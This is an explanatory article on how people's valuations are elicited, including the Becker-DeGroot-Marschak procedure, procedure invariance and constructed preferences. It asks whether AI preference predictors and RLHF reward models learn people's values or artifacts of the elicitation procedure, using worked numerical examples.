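# Do AI models that predict people's valuations learn preferences or the elicitation procedure?

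## How people's valuations are elicited and what an AI model learns from them

A valuation is how much a person thinks a thing is worth, usually in money. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they ask for a price, offer a choice or request a rating, and treat the answer as a measurement. The elicitation procedure is their full method, which consists of the question, the response scale, the payment rule and the surrounding information. Economists use the answers to estimate demand, firms and charities use them to set prices, and AI developers now collect millions of related judgements as training data.

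The valuations people give depend partly on the procedure used to elicit them. In *True Context-dependent Preferences?*, Mazar, Koszegi and Ariely (2013) had students bid real money for a travel mug. The students bid much more for the same mug when the announced prices made a high price likely. An AI model trained on those bids could predict new ones well just from the announced prices, so its accuracy would be poor evidence that it had learned what a mug is worth to anyone.

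### Ways of asking

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person says they would pay to get an item, and willingness to accept (WTA) is the least they say they would take to give it up. In the gambling experiments that Slovic reviews in *The Construction of Preference*, people answered the buying question with the highest price they would pay to play a gamble, and the selling question with the lowest price at which they would part with a ticket to play it.

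Direct choice doesn't require people to state a number. In one version, a seller names a price and the person either buys the item or doesn't. This is easy to understand but yields little information. Berry, Fischer and Guiteras (2012) point out in *Eliciting and Utilizing Willingness to Pay* that someone who buys at $2 might have a maximum of $2.01 or $20. In their study, which sold water filters to households in northern Ghana, accepting an offer of 4 cedis means the household's willingness to pay is at least 4, and refusing an offer of 6 means it is below 6, whereas a stated price can be a specific amount such as 5.50. A choice between two items gives even less information, because it shows which one the person prefers but not by how much.

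A price list is a table of yes-or-no choices at rising prices, a format between a single offer and an open question. If a person agrees to buy at every price up to $4 and refuses from $5 on, the researcher infers that their willingness to pay is between $4 and $5.

Ratings do not express value in money. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk with four AI models and then rank the models, rate each conversation on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and state the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription. The participants came from an earlier study, whose interface hid the slider's numbers to prevent anchoring, in which a number people have already seen pulls the value they state toward it.

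That subscription question was hypothetical, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. Tymula, Woelbert and Glimcher (2013), in *Flexible valuations for consumer goods as measured by the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism*, cite several studies in which people with no incentive to tell the truth gave inflated values. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) takes the view that paid and unpaid answers are usually similar, and relies on it in its method. Labelers stated how much they would pay to move from a worse AI response to a better one, but no money changed hands because selling someone a better response is awkward in practice. Inflating every answer by the same factor would have little effect on comparisons between improvements, but it would badly distort estimates of what people would actually spend.

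With all these methods, the researcher has no independent record of the right answer, but induced value provides one. For example, the experimenter offers a card redeemable for $3, which is worth $3 to anyone who wants it only for the money. A stated WTP of $5 for that card is therefore a mistake, but the researcher can't tell whether the same answer for a mug is wrong, because it might be accurate.

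### The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure

A person who thinks their answer will set the price has a reason to answer low. The usual remedy is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) procedure, published in 1964. Berry and colleagues recount an earlier use of the idea. In 1797, Goethe wanted to learn what one of his poems was worth to the publisher Friedrich Vieweg, so he invited Vieweg to bid against a secret price in a sealed envelope. Goethe's lawyer told Vieweg the price, so the bid could not measure the poem's value to him.

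For a buyer, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The experimenter shows the item and announces the price distribution, meaning the set of prices that may come up and the probability of each. The span of these prices is the price range.
2. The buyer states the most they would pay. This is their bid.
3. The experimenter draws one price at random from the distribution.
4. If the drawn price is at or below the bid, the buyer gets the item and pays the drawn price, not the bid. If it is above the bid, the buyer gets nothing and pays nothing.

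Suppose the item is worth $4 to the buyer. The table shows the buyer's gain for three possible bids. The gain is $4 minus the price if they buy the item and zero otherwise.

| Drawn price | Bid $3 | Bid $4 | Bid $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | buys, gains $2.00 | buys, gains $2.00 | buys, gains $2.00 |
| $3.50 | no purchase, $0 | buys, gains $0.50 | buys, gains $0.50 |
| $5.00 | no purchase, $0 | no purchase, $0 | buys, loses $1.00 |
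| $7.00 | no purchase, $0 | no purchase, $0 | no purchase, $0 |

If the draw is $2, all three bidders pay $2, so bidding $3 does not make the item cheaper. The low bid only makes the buyer miss a bargain if the draw is $3.50, and the high bid only commits the buyer to a bad purchase if the draw is $5.

The same reasoning covers any value *v*, bid *b* and drawn price *p*. The buyer gains *v* − *p* if *p* ≤ *b*, and zero otherwise. A bid below *v* forgoes a gain if the price is between *b* and *v*. A bid above *v* brings a loss if the price is above *v* but no higher than *b*. At any other price, the buyer gains the same amount as from bidding *v*. The truthful bid therefore never does worse than another bid and sometimes does better, so economists call it a weakly dominant strategy.

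A seller instead states the least they would take for an item they own, and sells at the drawn price if it is at or above that minimum. Suppose again that the item is worth $4 to its owner. An owner who asks for $6 keeps the item at a draw of $5 and misses a gain of $1. An owner who asks for $3 has to sell at a draw of $3.50 and loses 50 cents. Asking for $4 avoids both the missed gain and the loss.

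A procedure is incentive-compatible if, under stated assumptions, no answer leaves a person better off than the truthful one. The main assumption here is that the person cares only about what they end up owning and paying. Someone who also minds the disappointment of a missed purchase may do better with a different bid. The argument holds at each possible price separately, so it doesn't depend on how likely each price is. A buyer with a $4 value should bid $4 whether low or high prices are more likely. The mug result is therefore hard for the theory to explain, because the students in that experiment were bidding under these rules.

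### Procedure invariance and elicitation artifacts

Procedure invariance is the assumption that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same preference. Slovic treats it as one half of a more general principle. The other half is description invariance, the assumption that rewording the options does not change the preference. If both fail, it is hard to describe a person as maximising any single measure of value, because their ordering of the options changes with the method.

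An elicitation artifact is a part of the recorded answer that comes from the procedure rather than from how much the person values the item. Not every effect of the procedure is an artifact. Mazar and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a bid might rise with the announced prices. The buyer might sensibly infer from high prices that the product is good, or might enjoy a thing more because it is expensive, as some people enjoy a real Rolex more than a copy they cannot tell apart from it. In both cases the buyer values the product more, and the higher bid accurately reflects that. The change in the bid is an artifact only in the third case, where the prices draw the buyer's attention away from the benefit of owning the product.

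The definition also assumes that there is a value for the artifact to distort. Slovic reads the experimental record as favouring the view that people often form a preference while answering, with no settled value beforehand. Such a preference is called a constructed preference. Slovic compares this view to that of the third baseball umpire in his opening story, which he borrows from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them.

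This makes the distinction between value and artifact less sharp but doesn't remove it. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a person who picks one response over another in 75% of contexts. They regard that as a weak preference, which a model can reasonably learn. But they object to counting variation as a preference when it depends on surface wording or presentation order.

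### Models that predict the answers

A preference predictor is any statistical or AI model that forecasts a person's choices, prices or ratings. AI systems do this in three main ways.

Some models learn from records of past choices. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher (2026) assembled 317 million human judgements of 2.8 million texts and set 42 prediction tasks, including predicting whether an academic paper will win a prize. Models trained directly on the judgements matched people's preferences more closely than written criteria did. Choice records are attractive because they can reflect tastes that nobody has managed to put into words, but they can also implicitly reflect the circumstances in which people chose.

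A language model can also answer as if it were a particular person. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the profile of each of their participants and ran it through the same experiment. The simulated participants reproduced the overall ranking of the four AI models. On individual judgements, they fell far short of people's consistency with themselves, and they favoured certain screen positions more strongly than people did. Such a predictor can therefore add its own procedural effects to those already in the human answers.

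Reward models are the third kind, and they affect the most people. A reward model predicts human judgements of AI outputs, and developers use it to train another model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Typically, an annotator picks the better of two responses, and the reward model learns to give that response a higher score. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, this method depends on the assumptions that the annotator has a preference about the responses and that the task captures it. If either assumption is false, they argue, the reward model may learn framing effects and random answers along with people's values. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), an analysis of what people reward in AI responses, adds that such feedback also reflects which responses and tasks the participants happened to encounter.

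### Why check an AI against paid answers

Suppose an AI system predicts that a person would pay $12 for a lamp. The obvious check, asking the person whether the prediction is right, may be unreliable because it depends on introspection, and there is a good deal of evidence that people introspect badly.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. On four trials per participant, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants did not report the swap in 91% of these trials, and some wrote confident reasons for a choice they had not made. Wu connects this to an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of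 them mentioned its position as a reason. Wu's results give reason to doubt that people can judge whether an AI has described them correctly, although failing to notice a swap is not quite the same as misjudging a forecast, and the texts in the study were unfamiliar ones that participants had little reason to care about.

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) comes closer to the case of the lamp. Its 267 participants made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions describing how they like to choose. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 received the choices and another received the instructions, and each predicted what the participant would do in 13 new problems. The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time, and the copy with the instructions 71%. When participants had to pick one of the two to decide for them, they picked the better predictor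 no more often than chance. This was a demanding test, because a gap of three percentage points is less than half a question in 13, although the gap was wider for some individuals. But participants believed the gap was much larger than it was.

People can also misstate why they want something. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) proposes that workers overstate urgency as their reason for wanting help with emails, partly because urgent cases are easy to remember and partly because it sounds unprofessional to admit wanting less mental effort.

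In paid elicitation, the researcher records the AI's forecast, then compares it with what the person bids for the lamp under the BDM rules, with real money at stake. The person never sees the forecast and does not have to judge the AI or explain anything, so a persuasive account of why the lamp suits them cannot improve the AI's score. Ellis and Huang took a similar precaution. Their participants knew that their own choices in the new problems could determine their bonus, but not that those choices would also be used to score the AI. Otherwise, some might have chosen so as to agree with their own instructions.

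Payment can give people a reason to answer carefully and honestly. It doesn't change the rest of the procedure, including the announced prices, the wording and whether people are asked to buy or sell. This applies to the mug bids, which were paid.

An AI model that predicts the paid answers may have learned how much each person values the item, how the procedure affects what people bid, or some mixture of the two. Learning the procedure's effects is not a fault in itself, since a model that forecasts mug bids would do worse if it ignored the announced price distribution. It becomes a problem when someone treats the forecast as a measure of what the person wants, for instance by letting an AI agent use it to spend that person's money in a shop where nobody has announced a price distribution.

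## Why accurate prediction of answers does not identify preferences

Suppose an AI agent can predict exactly what a person will bid for a mug when the announced prices run from zero to $10. The agent then finds the mug in a shop for $4.10 and has to decide whether to buy it for them. The right decision depends on what the mug is worth to that person.

The recorded answer *y* depends on the value *v* and the procedure *m* through some rule *f*, so *y* = *f*(*v*, *m*). If all the training data come from one procedure, *m* never changes, and many different pairs of *v* and *f* produce exactly the same answers. Economists say that such data do not identify *v*. Collecting more data of the same kind reduces random error but gives no reason to prefer one pair to another.

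### A worked example

Suppose the announced prices pull bids toward the middle of their range. The range starts at zero and *R* is its top, so the middle is *R*/2, and the bid is

*y* = *a*·*v* + (1 − *a*)·*R*/2

The number *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the person's own value in the bid. At *a* = 1 the bid is truthful, and at *a* = 0 it is the midpoint. This rule was invented to keep the arithmetic easy, not estimated from an experiment.

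The person bids $4.40 when *R* is $10. It could be that *a* is 0.6 and the mug is worth $4 to them, which gives $2.40 + $2.00, or that *a* is 0.8 and the mug is worth $4.25, which gives $3.40 + $1.00. The agent should leave the mug in the shop in the first case and buy it in the second. Rearranging the formula gives *v* = 5 − 0.6/*a*, so every value from zero (with *a* = 0.12) up to $4.40 (with *a* = 1) fits the same bid.

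Collecting bids from a thousand people on a hundred products would leave the same problem if *R* stayed at $10. For any given *a*, an analyst can calculate the value that would produce each bid exactly, so every *a* that leaves no value below zero fits the bids equally well. The analyst can still rank the products if *a* is the same for all of them, because a higher bid then means a higher value. That ranking would be enough for an agent choosing which of two mugs to give someone as a present, but not for one deciding whether to pay $4.10. Even the ranking can be wrong if the range affects bids on some products more than on others.

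Changing the range looks like the obvious remedy, because the two explanations then predict different bids.

| Explanation | Bid at *R* = $10 | Bid at *R* = $20 |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.6, *v* = $4.00 | $4.40 | $6.40 |
| *a* = 0.8, *v* = $4.25 | $4.40 | $5.40 |

If the person bids $6.40 at the wider range, the second explanation is wrong. But this conclusion assumes that the pull is toward the midpoint. If the pull is instead toward *c*·*R*, where *c* is unknown, the two bids give only two equations, *a*·*v* = 2.40 and (1 − *a*)·*c* = 0.20, for three unknowns. With *c* = 0.5, the midpoint, the mug is worth $4. With *c* = 1, a pull toward the highest price, *a* is 0.8 and the mug is worth $3. With *c* = 0.4, *a* is 0.5 and the mug is worth $4.80. A bid at a third range would not distinguish these versions, because they all predict the same bid at every *R*.

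The calculation also assumes that *v* stays the same when the prices change. Mazar and colleagues raise the possibility that buyers take high prices as a sign of quality. Such a buyer might value the mug at $4.40 in one case and $6.40 in the other, and bid truthfully both times.

Researchers can find *a* by keeping *R* at $10 and taking bids on items of known value, such as cards redeemable for cash. A person with *a* = 0.6 and a pull toward $5 bids $3.80 for a $3 card and $5.60 for a $6 card. The bid rises by $1.80 when the value rises by $3, so *a* is 1.80/3 = 0.6, wherever the pull is centred. The card's value then contributes 0.6 × $3 = $1.80 to the first bid, and the pull contributes the other $2.00. Subtracting that $2.00 from the mug bid and dividing by 0.6 gives a value of $4 for the mug.

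This calculation applies the value of *a* from cards to mugs, but *a* may differ between them. People may be surer of the worth of a $3 card than of a mug, so the range may influence their answers about cards less. If *a* were 0.9 for cards and 0.6 for mugs, the same calculation would put the mug at $4.33. The agent would then buy it for $4.10, although it is worth only $4 to the person.

An AI model can predict all these bids without any of this work, and nothing inside it has to correspond to *v*.

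### Behaviour, goals and irrationality

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) addresses this problem for behaviour in general, not just bidding. It describes a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives a number to each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. The planner is the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the person's biases and limitations. In the mug example, *v* belongs to the reward function, while *a* and the pull belong to the planner.

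Armstrong and Mindermann then assume an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation. This observer predicts perfectly and would learn nothing more from watching, but still cannot rule out any reward function. This is because, for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs the behaviour. Someone who bids $4.40 could love mugs, hate them or not care. Armstrong and Mindermann also build on a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that whatever an agent does on the person's behalf, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

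Scientists routinely face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. Some absurd pairs come very close to that minimum:

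- The person wants nothing, and the planner just outputs what they do.
- The person is perfectly rational, and what they want in each situation is to do exactly what they do.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and always picks the worst action by their own lights.

Each of these adds only a few lines of code to a description of the behaviour. A sensible account, in which the person moderately wants a mug and the price range misleads them a bit, has to include the size of every bias. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. An account of that result has to include the existence of anchoring, why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is in each individual.

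Some parts of this argument are better supported than others. The claim that any reward function fits is a theorem, though a nearly trivial one. The claim that absurd pairs can be short holds for programming languages in which a handful of basic operations are short, which seems a mild condition. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible pairs are longer, and they support this with informal arguments, for example that people disagree about what is rational and that nobody has found a simple method for separating goals from biases. Even if the conjecture were false, the simplicity rule would still struggle to identify preferences. Reversing both the reward function and the planner in any sensible pair gives a program of about the same length that predicts identical behaviour but attributes the opposite preferences to the person.

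Evidence beyond behaviour might help. In an example from the same paper, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win the money and think she probably will because her cards are good. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think she probably will lose because he is playing confidently. Someone who could read her decision procedure could check whether it uses the cards or Bob's manner, provided its variables mean what they appear to mean. Searching a neural network for a quantity that represents *v* would depend on the same condition.

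Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that preferences can be known. People often agree about what others want and when they are making mistakes, so they must share some assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set of them, together with enough data, will be sufficient. The mug example needs only two, that a $3 card is worth $3 to the person and that the range shifts bids for mugs as it does bids for cards. These are enough to calculate what the mug is worth to the person, but neither can be inferred from the bids for mugs. The first is hard to dispute, while the second is a guess about psychology that may well be wrong.

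### Preferences discovered or constructed

All of this assumes that *v* exists. *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (Plott, 1996) defends that assumption with the discovered preference hypothesis, which says that people have coherent preferences but may not act on them in unfamiliar tasks. It holds that with enough incentive and experience, people come to make considered choices that reflect those preferences. Some evidence fits this hypothesis. Slovic reports that two teams eliminated preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on another, by using markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

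If Plott is right, a claim that an AI has modelled someone's preference is a claim about the answers they would give after practice, which they may never have given. A model that predicts first-time bids perfectly could still fail to predict those answers. A researcher could test this by letting people bid repeatedly at both ranges and checking whether the $4.40 and the $6.40 move toward a common figure that the AI had forecast. Convergence would be suggestive but not conclusive, because people who lose money by being inconsistent have a reason to settle on a consistent answer, even one they have just made up.

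Slovic holds that people often make up an answer using whatever strategy the task invites. They start from a number in view and adjust it, go by the most important attribute, ignore features the options share, or think of extra features that favour one option. According to the back cover of a later book that Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic edited, people use whatever cues are available, even misleading ones. The claim is about important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar options, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. It is less obviously true of what a regular customer will pay for their usual coffee.

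Where people construct their preferences, the *v* in the formula is only a number that makes the equation balance. An AI could still model how a person arrives at answers, and it would succeed if it predicted the bid under each way of asking. Those predictions would not determine what the shopping agent should do, unless the shop counts as another way of asking and the agent only forecasts what the person would do there. Slovic cites another possibility from work on environmental surveys, in which he and two colleagues argued that survey designers should act like architects who help people build a defensible value, not like archaeologists who uncover an existing one. An agent that took this approach would help the person think about the mug before buying anything.

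The main evidence for construction is that different procedures give different answers, but random error makes this evidence weaker than it looks. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, point out that two procedures need not be equally noisy. If everyone mildly prefers a safe gamble to a risky one, but people make few errors when choosing and many when stating prices, 90% might choose the safe gamble while only 60% price it higher, with no change in anyone's preference. Tests of whether preferences are stable rely on assumptions about the errors and about how people differ, so a failed test may mean only that those assumptions were wrong. Noise can't easily explain the mug bids, though, because unbiased errors would leave the average bid the same at both ranges, and the wider range raises it.

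### Keeping only the choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid assuming a hidden value by defining what is better for a person directly in terms of what the person chooses. They split each choice situation into the available options and the ancillary conditions, such as the order of a list or exposure to an anchor, which may affect the choice but which an outside planner would treat as irrelevant. Option *x* is "unambiguously chosen" over *y* if the person never picks *y* in a relevant situation where *x* is also available.

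For the mug, this gives a range of values. Someone who bids $4.40 under one price range and $6.40 under the other would buy it at $4.10 in both conditions and at $7 in neither. The mug is therefore better for them than $4.10, and $7 is better than the mug. At $5 they would buy in one condition but not the other, and Bernheim and Rangel accept that the ranking is ambiguous. An AI that had modelled the preference in their sense would predict which choices stay the same across conditions and report "between $4.40 and $6.40" rather than a single price.

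Under weak assumptions the relation never forms a cycle, however erratic the choices are, and Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other relation that is always consistent with people's choices makes finer distinctions. However, adding conditions can widen the gap it leaves undecided and can never narrow it. For example, with a price range up to $40, the formula with *a* = 0.6 and *v* = $4 gives a bid of $10.40, which would leave everything between $4.40 and $10.40 undecided.

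Agreement across conditions also doesn't guarantee accuracy. With *a* = 0.6 the mug is worth $4, yet the person would buy it at $4.10 under both ranges, because both pull the bid upward. The agent that follows the unambiguous choice then loses them 10 cents. Bernheim and Rangel would probably reject this description, since it assumes a value behind the choices. But they allow analysts to discard choices in which the person misperceived the options. They mention American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that these visitors want to be run over. Bids from people with a game form misconception, who misunderstand how their answer leads to an outcome, seem to be good candidates for removal. *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method* (Cason and Plott, 2012)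 traces wrong prices for a card worth exactly $2 to this kind of mistake.

### The objection to purifying preferences

Analysts who remove choices as mistakes need some idea of what the person would have chosen without the mistake. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that there is often no fact about what the person would have chosen. Infante and colleagues use "purification" to mean trying to reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. They regard Bernheim and Rangel's approach as similar.

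In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, people who had been given a mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while people choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. A difference that large is hard to justify, but we can't tell from this inconsistency alone whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Infante and colleagues test the idea of error-free preferences by imagining two people. Joe is an ordinary man who takes whichever of cake or fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings but perfect reasoning, memory and self-control. He knows everything about the health effects of fruit and the pleasure of cake, but reasoning may still not settle which is better overall. If it doesn't, he can follow his inclination toward the one in front, as Joe does, without making a reasoning error. Removing Joe's errors therefore does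 not necessarily leave a preference that is independent of the display. Infante and colleagues conclude that purifying preferences by removing errors assumes that each person contains a perfectly rational agent whose choices are distorted by faulty psychology, and that nobody has explained psychologically how this inner agent would form its preferences.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification against this charge by relying on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how they reason. That may remove the need for an inner agent, but it doesn't determine which of the two mug prices, if either, reflects preferences, because $3.12 in both conditions would be as coherent as $7.12 in both.

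Infante and colleagues do accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy suppliers sell an identical product, we can safely assume that customers would rather pay less, so choosing the more expensive tariff is a mistake. A card redeemable for $3 is similar, but an ordinary mug is not, which is another reason to be careful about applying *a* from cards to mugs.

They also suggest a more modest project, which they call regularisation. A doctor treating an unconscious patient might have the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey and adjust them to fit a model that can guide treatment. The doctor can do this without believing that the patient held the adjusted preferences all along. An AI developer does much the same thing by subtracting $2.00 from a bid of $4.40, dividing by 0.6 and giving the agent a limit of $4. The developer can defend the $4 as a sensible spending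 rule but, on this view, not as the price the person really had in mind.

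## When the BDM procedure should reveal true values, in theory

The BDM procedure is meant to make corrections like this unnecessary by giving the buyer a reason to state *v* itself. For this to work, the buyer must care only about what they end up owning and paying, and must know what the item is worth to them. The announced prices must not change that worth. The buyer must also understand the rules and make the effort to act on them.

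These assumptions are easiest to meet for a card redeemable for $3, where bidding truthfully is best for anyone who prefers more money to less. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), which used the procedure to value AI-generated text, claims that truthful bidding is best whether or not people maximise expected utility (the probability-weighted average utility of the possible outcomes). This claim is too broad, and it fails most clearly when the item is itself a gamble.

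### Gambles and the independence axiom

Under the independence axiom of expected utility theory, a person who prefers A to B should also prefer a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C, and likewise at any other odds. C is equally likely in both gambles, so it shouldn't affect the comparison.

Someone selling a lottery ticket under the BDM rules faces a mixture of this kind. The price they state determines whether they sell at a particular offer, but other offers may lead to a different outcome. If the axiom fails, the price they should state may differ from the lowest sum they would accept in a direct exchange for the ticket.

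Suppose a pessimist values gambles by replacing the probability of winning at least a given amount with the square of that probability. A ticket with a 50% chance of $100 is then worth 0.25 × $100 = $25 to them, so they would prefer a certain $30. They own the ticket, and the experimenter flips a coin to decide whether to offer $30 for it or offer nothing.

If they truthfully ask for $25, they sell when the offer is $30 and otherwise keep the ticket. This gives them a 25% chance of $100, a 50% chance of $30 and a 25% chance of nothing. The chance of $100 gets a weight of 0.0625, and the 75% chance of at least $30 gets 0.5625, so the $30 outcome gets the difference, 0.5. The prospect is worth 0.0625 × $100 + 0.5 × $30 = $21.25. If they ask for $31, they always keep the ticket, which is worth $25. They should therefore ask for more than $30, even though they would gladly exchange the ticket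 for $30.

*'Preference Reversal' and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods* (Karni and Safra, 1987) showed that in experiments of this type, the procedure can elicit what gambles are worth to a person if and only if the person's preferences are linear in the probabilities, which the pessimist's are not. The paper also showed that preference reversals need not involve circular preferences. The pessimist chooses $30 over the ticket and then prices the ticket above $30, but a single consistent ranking of prospects produces both answers. An AI trained only on the prices would wrongly predict that this person prefers the ticket to $30.

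### Expectations about ordinary goods

Bidding for an ordinary item such as a mug is a gamble, because the buyer doesn't know whether they will get it or what it will cost. *The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism is not necessarily incentive compatible, even for non-random goods* (Horowitz, 2006) argues that the procedure may not reveal true values even for such items. As Tymula and colleagues explain the argument, the best bid can differ from the item's value if the buyer cares about the probability of buying or about which prices were likely, both of which depend on the announced price distribution.

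If buyers are disappointed when they miss out, their best bid can differ from their true value and depend on the range of possible prices. Suppose a mug is worth $4 to a buyer, but missing it feels like losing $2 multiplied by the probability they expected of getting it. If prices are uniform from zero to $10, their best bid is $5. They then expect to get the mug half the time, so missing it feels like losing $1, the same as the loss from paying $5 for a $4 mug. If prices instead go up to $20, their best bid is about $4.44, because they expect to get the mug only 22% of the time and are less disappointed to miss it.

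This is a simple case of reference-dependent preferences, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to what they expected. The wider range lowers the bid here. Tymula and colleagues point out that some of the best-known models of this kind also predict lower bids when a high price is likely, whereas they observed higher bids.

Expected prices could have the reverse effect. Someone who expected to pay $8 may see a price of $5 as a saving, while someone who expected to pay $2 may see it as a loss. If this comparison matters more to buyers than the disappointment of missing the mug, bids rise with the announced prices. Reference-dependence can therefore explain a shift in either direction, so it is hard to test with bids alone.

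Horlick, Palma and Drichoutis (2025), in *BDM Variance Pre-Analysis Plan*, proposed a different explanation based on preferences, this time for people selling a $3 card. If offers run up to $12, a seller who asks for $12 almost certainly keeps the card and gets exactly $3, while a seller who asks for $3 gets anything from $3 to $12. They predicted that cautious people would ask for more to make the outcome more certain. But a truthful seller never gets less than $3, so asking for more gives up money without protecting against any loss. The prediction also failed. According to the plan for their next experiment, *BDM Design Elements Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026), sellers' risk preferences were not correlated with how much the range of offers changed their asking prices.

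### What a wrong answer costs

Even where the truthful answer is best, other answers may be almost as good. Suppose prices are uniform from zero to *R*, and a buyer with value *v* bids a higher amount *b*. The bid does harm only if the price falls between *v* and *b*, which happens with probability (*b* − *v*)/*R*. The average loss in those cases is half the gap, (*b* − *v*)/2. Multiplying the two gives

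expected loss = (*b* − *v*)²/(2*R*)

The formula also applies to a bid below *v*, where the loss is a missed bargain, and to a seller's answer. It agrees with a calculation in *Designing Experimental Auctions for Marketing Research* (Lusk, Alexander and Rousu, 2004), in which a $2 error in a $10 range costs 20 cents whether the item is worth $2, $5 or $8.

Sellers in the experiment by Horlick and colleagues asked for an average of $5.45 for their $3 card when offers ran up to $12. A single seller who gave that answer would lose an expected 2.45²/24, or about 25 cents. That is only 4% of the $6.38 or so that a truthful seller would earn on average, but the researcher records a value 82% too high. The expected loss grows with the square of the error, so an answer that is 10 cents off costs the seller less than a twentieth of a cent.

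Doubling the range of offers halves the penalty for the same error, so people have less reason to be careful when the range is wide. Less care makes answers more scattered, and it also raises their average if errors are larger in one direction. This can happen when a value is near the bottom of the range. With offers up to $12, a seller who values a card at $3 can ask for $9 too much but only $3 too little. People who named random amounts within the range would average $6, compared with $3 if offers stopped at $6.

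Lusk and colleagues recommend concentrating the possible prices around the person's likely value. In their simulations, a bell-shaped distribution centred on the true value raised the cost of errors by 70% to 80% compared with a uniform one. But a distribution like this also shows participants a plausible answer. Someone with no idea what a mug is worth could bid the centre and look well informed.

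### Deciding how hard to think

The penalty matters more when people aren't sure of their own values. *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* (Mamadehussene and Sguera, 2023) assumes that people need effort to learn their preferences. The price distribution affects how much that effort is worth, so bids can depend on the distribution even though the underlying preferences stay the same.

*Obtaining Costly Unverifiable Valuations from a Single Agent* (Segal-Halevi, Alkoby and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula for what the effort is worth in a closely related problem, where an expert decides whether to appraise an object properly. An expert who doesn't appraise it should bid the average of the values they consider possible. Appraising it is worth the expected gain from learning the value and bidding it, minus the expected gain from bidding that average.

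Suppose a mug is equally likely to be worth $2 or $8 to a buyer, who can find out which by thinking. If they don't think about it, they should bid $5.

| Possible prices | What thinking is worth |
|---|---|
| Always $1 | nothing, because they should buy either way |
| Always $5 | $1.50 |
| Always $9 | nothing, because they should refuse either way |
| Uniform from zero to $10 | 45 cents |
| Uniform from zero to $20 | 22.5 cents |

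The last two figures follow from the formula for expected loss, because a bid of $5 is wrong by $3 whichever value is true. A buyer who would give up 30 cents to avoid the thinking would think at the narrower range and guess at the wider one. In both cases the buyer bids their best estimate, so the procedure remains incentive-compatible, as Mamadehussene and Sguera say. Their experiment also supported the idea that the price distribution affects effort.

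But effort alone doesn't explain why average bids would rise. Buyers who think about the mug will bid $2 or $8, which averages $5, and those who don't will also bid $5. Thinking spreads the bids out, but it changes their average only if people's first guesses tend to be wrong in the same direction.

*Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) shows how this can happen to rational people. In a version of its example, a product is worth either zero or $9 to each person, with equal probability, and everyone gets a free trial. The trial is equally likely to impress everyone or only those for whom the product is worth $9. People can't tell which kind of trial they have had, and investigating further isn't worthwhile. Anyone who is impressed should bid $6, and anyone who isn't should bid zero. The average bid is therefore $6 when the trial impresses everyone and about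 $3 when it doesn't, while the average value is $4.50 in both cases.

Camara and colleagues propose asking participants to bet on the average bid before making their own bids, with rewards large enough to make further investigation worthwhile. In favourable conditions this recovers the average value in the population, but an agent shopping for one person needs that person's value.

*The Role of Cognitive Costs in Eliciting Valuations*, an abstract describing this kind of model, says the model fits a well-known puzzle from Richard Thaler. Thaler asked people to imagine lying on a beach on a hot day, wanting a beer. A friend offers to get one, but will buy it only if it costs no more than the price they state. The median answer was $2.65 if the beer came from a fancy hotel and $1.50 if it came from a run-down grocery, although people would drink the same beer on the same beach in both cases.

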